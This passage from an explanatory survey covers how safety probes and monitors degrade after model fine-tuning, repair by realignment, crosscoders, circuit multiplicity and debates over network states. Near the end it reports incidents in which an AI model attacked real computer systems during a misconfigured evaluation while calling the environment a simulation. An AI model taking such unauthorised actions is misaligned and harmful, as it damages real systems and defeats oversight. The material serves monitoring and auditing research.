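| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, which tends to preserve the activations too. Fine-tuning isn't designed to do this. The swapped tracker shows that activations can change even when outputs don't, so quantization doesn't necessarily preserve them.

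The monitors also differed widely. These figures combine all the updates.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0% |

Probes for personal information account for more than three quarters of all failures, partly because they started closer to the 0.70 line. Duan also suggests that personal details are a narrow, superficial property, which a model may represent along minor directions that fine-tuning easily moves.

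A small drop in AUC can hide a loss that matters in practice. For the high-stakes monitor, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases the monitor caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. AUC, like the margin used to study truth directions, also stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount.

The 2,520 cells are not all independent evidence. They come from 504 combinations, each with five probes trained on overlapping parts of the same data, and the merged LoRA cells nearly duplicate the separate ones. The fine-tuning results rest mainly on four trained additions for each of two models, though Duan trained the refusal addition three times, with similar results. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite these limits, but the exact percentages could easily change with other models or training data.

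### Repairing a probe without labels

The losses were mostly drift. In 42 cells that Duan checked, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Retraining requires labelled examples, so he also tried a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fitted a linear map A that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one. He then applied the frozen probe h to Ax′, where x′ is the updated model's activation. For the swapped tracker, A would swap the two numbers back.

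In a separate set of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and this realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion is lenient, since a cell counts as repaired if it regains half its lost AUC or rises back above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71. But the probes recovered well beyond this threshold. Those for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and those for harmfulness ended slightly above their original level. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse. One map served all four monitors at a given layer, so the fine-tuning seems to have moved the activations as a whole.

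Realignment requires activations from the old version, so an auditor has to keep the old weights or record activations before the update. The auditor should also repeat the check after every update, even if the frozen probe still seems to work. Suppose each update rotates the tracker's plane and its output rule by 10 degrees. On strings of up to three letters, the original parity probe makes no errors through seven updates, but after the eighth it labels every string of two or three letters odd. An auditor could see the failure coming from the probe's scores, though not from its accuracy, because the score for aab falls from 1 before the first update to 0.06 after the seventh.

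An auditor with little time can start with the monitors most likely to fail. Duan trained a model to predict the drops from information available before the update, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original quality. It ranked the cells better than simple averages did for types of update that were not in its training data (a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.58), but hardly better for a language model that was not in its training data.

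### Anchored probes after an update

Bakker and Louizos tested whether anchors could prevent the problem. They trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts using XSTest, the dataset used for Duan's refusal-compliance monitor, and then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. A "local" anchored probe uses activations from one layer, while a "global" one joins the activations of six layers into one vector before computing the angles. The table shows the average drop in AUC, in hundredths, as a range over four fine-tuning settings.

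| Model | Ordinary probe | Global anchored | Local anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0–9.8 | 3.3–4.2 | 4.0–7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8–8.1 | 0.1–1.2 | 6.5–13.0 |

Global anchored probes lost the least on both models, but on the larger model, local anchored probes lost more than ordinary probes in every setting. Anchoring alone can therefore make a probe lose more, and much of the global probes' advantage may come from reading six layers at once. The ordinary probes in the table each read a single layer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of reading more layers.

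These results used the anchors' old activations. Bakker and Louizos also tried running the anchors through the updated model. This usually helped the local probes but did little for the global ones, and it made the global ones clearly worse on the 3B model after training on 512 examples. We might have expected a large improvement, because using old activations is what ruined the anchored probe in the tracker. Presumably the updates didn't move anchors and prompts together the way a swap or a rotation would. The choice of measure also matters. Replacing the angle with its cosine, which carries exactly the same information, roughly doubled the global probes' losses on the 3B model.

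The ordinary probes in this experiment also did much worse than Duan's on the same kind of task. Their average loss after fine-tuning was about 0.05 or more in every setting, whereas in Duan's data at most 12% of refusal-compliance cells had a large drop. An auditor should not assume that a monitor is robust because it kept working after someone else's fine-tuning.

### Matching features across checkpoints

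A probe follows one property that the auditor chose in advance. To find out which features appear or vanish, researchers compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training. Training a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each checkpoint doesn't work well, because SAEs differ from seed to seed even on the same model. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one list of features for several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, write it as

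f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc) and x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c,

with the loss

L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖W_dec,i^c‖.

Here x_c is the activation of checkpoint c for a given token, and f is a single list of feature strengths for all the checkpoints. Each feature i has a separate direction W_dec,i^c in each checkpoint. The lengths of these directions show where the feature is present. For two checkpoints, the relative norm is

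‖W_dec,i^2‖ / (‖W_dec,i^1‖ + ‖W_dec,i^2‖),

which is near 0 if the feature belongs to checkpoint 1, near 1 if it belongs to checkpoint 2, and about 0.5 if they share it. For the original and swapped trackers, the "odd" feature would have the direction (−1, 0) in one and (0, −1) in the other. Both have the same length, so the crosscoder correctly reports a shared feature.

A feature can be present without mattering to a task, so Bayazit and colleagues also estimated how much deleting each feature would affect the model's choice between a right and a wrong word. They then divided this effect at each checkpoint by its sum over all the checkpoints. The table shows some results for Pythia-1B on subject–verb agreement, after training on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

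| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "man", including inside words | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features tended to detect particular word fragments, while later ones tended to detect grammatical categories. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages gave way to features shared by several languages. Accuracy on the agreement task was already above 90% after 4 billion training tokens and then stayed level, but new features kept appearing. Two checkpoints can therefore perform equally well on a task while relying on partly different features.

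The "man" feature seems to vanish and return, but before reporting that, an auditor should consider whether the crosscoder itself made the feature disappear. Suppose a feature adds a component of length s to a checkpoint's activation and the crosscoder rebuilds a length t of it. This contributes (s − t)² + t to the loss, which is smallest at t = s − 0.5, or at t = 0 if s is below 0.5. If an update shrank the tracker's parity number from ±1 to ±0.4, the tracker's answers would stay the same, but the crosscoder would give parity no direction in the new version, so parity would appear lost. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which discusses crosscoders for models that learn several tasks in turn, says this pressure towards zero helps isolate features that belong to only some of the models. It does, but it can also make a weak feature look absent.

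The shared list f causes a different problem because it forces a feature to fire on the same tokens in every checkpoint. A feature that gradually came to respond to more words might therefore show up as two features, one that vanishes and one that appears. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) relaxes this constraint in a study of the matrix that converts final activations into token scores. Its method lets a feature switch off for a token at some checkpoints and not at others, while the feature keeps the same number at every checkpoint. The auditor still has to define what counts as the same feature, since a feature could keep its number while its direction, strength and tokens all changed.

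Bayazit and colleagues also report that their results depend on which checkpoints they compared, and that features from early checkpoints are hard to interpret. When checkpoints are far apart in training, the crosscoder has more features that never fire and rebuilds the activations less accurately. The researchers estimated each feature's effect from gradients instead of deleting the feature, so these estimates don't strictly establish causes.

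### The same state or the same label?

If a realigned probe labels every prompt as it did before the update, that may be only weak evidence that the model's state is unchanged. All four of Duan's monitors predict properties of the prompt, and the prompts are the same before and after the update. The map A is also fitted to reproduce the old model's activations. The realigned probe therefore estimates how the old model would have represented the text, which an auditor could mistake for the new model's state.

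For example, suppose the tracker has a third number, for the parity of the b's, and an update makes the output depend on that number instead of the first. A probe for the parity of the a's would stay perfectly accurate without any repair. But the number it reads would no longer affect the output, so calling it the tracker's "even" state would be wrong on every string of odd length.

An auditor of a language model could look for prompts on which the two versions behave differently, such as requests that the old version refused and the new one grants. If the probe is meant to detect an intention to refuse, its label should change on these prompts. If the label stays the same, the probe is detecting something about the text or the old model's reaction to it. Accuracy on prompts that both versions treat alike doesn't show whether the probe detects the intention.

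An intervention would be stronger evidence. The auditor can run the new model on two prompts that the realigned probe labels differently, copy only the component that the probe reads from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it did in the old model. In the tracker with three numbers, copying the first number changed the old model's answer but doesn't change the new model's, so this test would reveal the problem.

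Stitching tests the whole activation instead of one component. The auditor fits a map from the old model's activations to the new model's, inserts a mapped activation into the new model, and checks whether the new model continues as it would from its own activation. If it doesn't, the result is as hard to interpret as any other failed swap. Csiszárik and colleagues got better results when they trained the map on the stitched network's output, but such a map can learn to produce the right answers itself, so the auditor should fit the map to the activations alone.

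## Is there one correct way to divide a network's activity?

Comparing a state across two versions of a model assumes that each version has definite states to compare. But even the parity tracker has two states by its behaviour and seven by exact equality on short strings. A sceptic can turn such disagreements into an argument:

1. A division of a network's activity into states is correct only if the standards of good explanation single it out.
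2. Those standards admit several incompatible divisions.
3. Therefore no division is correct, and there is no fact about how many states a network has.

The triviality argument relied on contrived maps, which an auditor can reject. This argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns only divisions that pass the usual tests.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested the second premise on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

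Researchers looked for explanations of a network in two ways. Starting from the network, they searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give every answer correctly on their own, and found 85. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate by choosing a threshold that divides its activations into 0 and 1. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent readings. Starting instead from two algorithms for XOR, they looked for units that could play the role of each algorithm's intermediate steps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They found such units for both algorithms, with 159 successful mappings in total.

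The two algorithms ask different questions about the inputs.

| Inputs | At least one is 1? Not both? | Only the first is 1? Only the second? |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | no, yes | no, no |
| 01 | yes, yes | no, yes |
| 10 | yes, yes | yes, no |
| 11 | yes, no | no, no |

Both algorithms have three intermediate states, but they group the inputs differently. The middle column puts 01 and 10 in the same state and separates 00 from 11, while the right-hand column puts 00 and 11 in the same state and separates 01 from 10. The sceptic's argument depends on this kind of conflict.

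Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

However, different explanations can divide the activity in the same way. For another XOR network, the paper's appendix lists 12 mappings of four algorithms. A unit that represents "both inputs are 1" in one algorithm represents "not both" in another, which is the same division with the labels swapped. All 12 mappings divide every unit they use in the same way. They differ in the names of the gates, the number of steps in the algorithm, and which of two interchangeable units performs a step.

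Some circuit readings of that network conflict. One unit's activation falls as more inputs are 1, so a low threshold separates 11 from the rest and a high threshold separates 00 from the rest. Using both thresholds would divide the activation into three levels. We can always reconcile two divisions by using both at once, but doing this for every acceptable division would eventually return us to counting activations as the same state only when they are exactly equal.

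### The same problem in language models

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looked for alternative explanations in three small pretrained models. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then gave the intermediate answer, such as "France", a higher probability than the final answer, such as "Paris".

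He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the model's preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. (He chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.) These findings show that an effect may not have a unique location, but the number of states could still be definite, because two groups of neurons could hold copies of the same state.

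Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the choice of method matters to an audit. He searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. He varied seven choices an analyst must make, using only settings from published work, and converted each circuit into a standard statement about how many components it has and which layers they are in. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour comes from many components in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it comes from a few in late layers.

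Using the same measure to evaluate all the circuits lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers they were in, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real about the model, but two auditors still couldn't count on getting the same answer. The study covers one model and one task, and it concerns where a mechanism is located, so it supports the second premise only indirectly.

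### Can stricter tests narrow the set?

One reply to the second premise is that the usual tests are too weak. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a model that answered multiple-choice questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. This test ruled out the idea that the neurons held the answer to a particular question.

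Training a network to do more tasks can also reduce the number of explanations that fit it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of one size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell with each added gate, up to four gates. But they found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so larger networks and more complex data don't necessarily leave only one explanation.

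They do not conclude that there is no fact about how a network works. They suggest that having several explanations may be acceptable if we only need to predict and control behaviour, but that we need stricter standards if an explanation has to be unique. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single one out in their experiments. They suggest a fuller use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation has to account for all of the network's internal states and justify causally whatever it leaves out. For the XOR network, this might replace the two rival algorithms with one larger account that includes both. They also recommend testing an explanation by several criteria, but allow that uniqueness may be unattainable. Classical mechanics similarly has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

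An auditor may not need to settle on one division, because acceptable divisions can agree about a particular claim. Both XOR algorithms put 00 and 01 in different states, so an auditor can report that difference without choosing between the algorithms. But whether 01 and 10 lead to the same state depends on which algorithm the auditor chooses.

### Several correct divisions

Pluralists reject the first premise. Williams and colleagues argue that a complex system has no single true decomposition. A biologist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and each level has its own mechanisms, none more real than the others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds a similar range in research on networks, where "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or a part of a circuit. On the pluralist view, asking how many states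 a network has is incomplete because the answer depends on what counts as a state, just as the number of parts in a car depends on what counts as a part.

Physicists face the same choice when they group the arrangements of a gas's molecules into macrostates, which are sets of arrangements that look alike in quantities such as energy. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) acknowledges that different physicists may choose different quantities and levels of precision, but argues that the resulting entropy is still objective because it objectively answers a question that interests humans. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008), by contrast, argues that even if nature does separate large scales from small ones, this doesn't tell us which quantities to group by, so it may be safest to treat the grouping as a useful expedient.

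In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore take a position between these two. The observer chooses what to observe, but the system's dynamics then determine the states. We first group the system's possible configurations by the value of the chosen observation, then split the groups until the current group predicts the next one as well as the whole past would.

The number of states we need depends on what we observe, but once we have chosen that, the number is a fact about the tracker. If we observe whether the parity tracker outputs "even" or "odd", the two groups are enough, since the current parity and the next letter determine the next parity. If we observe whether the string is longer than 50 letters, two groups are too few, because a short string may be one letter or fifty letters away from becoming a long one. We need a state for each length from 0 to 50 and another for everything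 longer, which makes 52. If we observe both, we need 103 states rather than 104, because the empty string can't be odd.

This answers the sceptic's conclusion as well as the first premise. Even if there is no fact about how many states a network has in general, there can be one about how many it has for a given observation. The reply doesn't help when two analysts ask the same question and get contradictory answers, as some of Mahale's analysts did.

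### The network's own divisions

Realists also reject the first premise, but they think some divisions belong to the network whatever question we ask. On this view, our explanatory standards are evidence about those divisions but don't make them correct. If the standards can't decide between two divisions, we may just need better tests.

One approach is to look for the divisions in the network's own dynamics. *Coarse grains* argues that the time scales of a physical system determine how to group its states. When we feed the tracker only b's, the parity stays constant while the length keeps changing, so this approach would group the activations by parity. When we feed it random letters, the parity flips half the time, while the length takes ten letters to pass through a ten-letter range. Grouping by length range now gives the slower-changing states, even though the output doesn't depend on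 length. Time scales can therefore give different states for different inputs to the same network.

Another version relies on agreement across networks. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge on them. The evidence is mixed. Pierucci and colleagues describe Huh and colleagues' proposal that more capable models tend towards a shared representation of reality. They also report that Gröger and colleagues found much weaker evidence for this after allowing for model size, although models still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can also differ in many of the features they find.

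One network can have a division that others lack. Only some of the models that tracked the order of objects computed parity separately. In those models, patching, probes, attention patterns and activation geometry all supported treating parity as a separate variable. These methods could have disagreed, so their agreement is good evidence that the separate variable was not a product of any one method. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption, such as that variables are represented linearly.

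Even a stable mechanism may not settle where one state ends and another begins. On a common realist view, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* objects that convention inevitably plays a part in deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type and where a mechanism ends. For example, the corrected tracker pulls its first number towards +1 or −1, depending on the number's sign. We could call this one mechanism that moves the number towards the nearer of two values, or two mechanisms that each move it towards one value. The dynamics are the same under either description. A realist can reply that the boundary at zero is real however we count the mechanisms.

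### Correctness as usefulness

Pragmatists think an account of a division is complete once the auditor has explained what the division predicts, which interventions it supports, and where it fails. Adding that it picks out the network's real states would not change any prediction. Similarly, Williams and colleagues recommend judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well they mirror a "real" structure.

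A division must still serve the stated purpose, and whether it does depends on the network. An auditor who wants to predict the parity tracker's answers can't use short and long strings as the states. Stating the purpose can also settle disputes, such as one Méloux and colleagues describe about swaps that may work by activating a dormant pathway. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still allow prediction and control. Such a swap might help steer a model even if it gives a false picture of how the model normally works.

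The main objection to pragmatism is that an auditor needs to know about untested inputs. A realist can explain why a division keeps working on new inputs by saying that it corresponds to something in the network. A pragmatist can say that the division's purpose includes working on new inputs, but then needs a reason to expect success before testing them. Evidence of a mechanism that shrinks small errors at every step would give both pragmatists and realists such a reason, so they often have reason to run the same experiments. But a pragmatist who judges a division only by its past success would have less reason to trust it on inputs that an adversary has chosen.

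### Possible distinctions and used ones

All these positions assume we can describe the divisions we are choosing between. Pierucci and colleagues argue that most possible divisions have no description. Every description in words, mathematics or code is a finite string of symbols, and we can number all such strings 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a site has infinitely many possible activations, Cantor's theorem implies that we can't number all the sets of activations in this way, so some sets have no description.

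Computers store numbers with finite precision, so every set of activations has a finite description, but it may be too long to write down. With 16 bits for each of 768 numbers, a site has about 10^3,699 possible activations. Describing an arbitrary set of them would take a yes or no for each possible activation, recording whether it belongs to the set.

The argument counts possible distinctions, and Pierucci and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine which ones a network uses. Determining this matters more than the count. The network's code and weights are a finite description, so if a distinction affects an outcome we can describe, such as a refusal, we can define it as "the activations from which the remaining layers produce a refusal". Sets of activations with no finite description are therefore poor candidates for distinctions that a real network uses. A more realistic worry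 is that a distinction the network uses may have no short description and match no human concept, but the counting argument doesn't establish this.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) helps to specify what an experiment would have to show. It separates six claims about a feature:

1. The activations contain information about it.
2. A decoder of a stated kind can recover it.
3. The analyst has found its direction.
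4. Replacing the activations with a reconstruction from features preserves behaviour.
5. Changing the feature affects behaviour by the claimed route.
6. The account predicts the results of interventions that it was not fitted to.

The first four claims can hold for the tracker's length, because a reconstruction that includes it preserves every answer. The fifth fails because the output doesn't depend on the length. An auditor who stopped at the fourth claim would wrongly conclude that the network uses the length.

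### States without names

Pierucci and colleagues also separate identifying a state from interpreting it. To identify a state, researchers specify how to find it, reproduce its activation pattern, and show that intervening on it has stable effects. To interpret it, they explain what it represents in human terms. The paper uses the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model uses but no human concept adequately captures. Its examples, all hypothetical, include a class of apparently unrelated internal states that are interchangeable in a model's later computation, although nobody can tell what they have in common.

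An auditor can track such a state without a word for what it represents. Suppose an auditor who has never thought of odd and even numbers studies the parity tracker. By swapping activations, the auditor finds that those after the empty string, b, aa and bb have interchangeable effects on later answers. The auditor calls this "state 1" rather than "even" and detects it by the sign of the first number. The auditor can then count its episodes, predict the answers and report that the string aba ends in the state where it started.

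A state may instead lack a name because the auditor has combined unrelated things. Suppose "state 2" contains odd strings of up to two letters and even strings of more than two. An auditor can detect it perfectly, and moving an activation out of it by flipping the parity changes the answer. But moving the activation out by changing only the length has no effect. State 2 combines parity, which the tracker uses, with length, which it doesn't use. Pierucci and colleagues recommend testing a candidate state on new data and comparing its effects with those of random directions. For state 2, the auditor would also have to move activations into and out of the state in several ways.

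An unnamed state is harder to track when the model is updated. If a property has a name, the auditor can collect new labelled examples and check whether the new model still represents it. For state 1, the only labels come from the old detector. The auditor can use them to look for a state with the same role in the new model, but if the state's position and role have both changed, the auditor has no independent way to recognise it.

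However, a familiar name can give false confidence. Pierucci and colleagues discuss incidents in 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a misconfigured evaluation. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was real. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its chain of thought alone. Pierucci and colleagues do not take the incidents as evidence of a xeno-representation, but they do show that an easily understood description can fail to identify the state behind an action.

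They conclude that people may sometimes have to control a model before they understand it. For example, an auditor could record how often a nameless state precedes unauthorised actions and raise an alarm whenever the state appears. To calibrate the alarm, the auditor needs past cases or tests in which such actions occurred. If the auditor had good evidence that the state was an intention to deceive, they could also anticipate kinds of harm that it had not yet caused.
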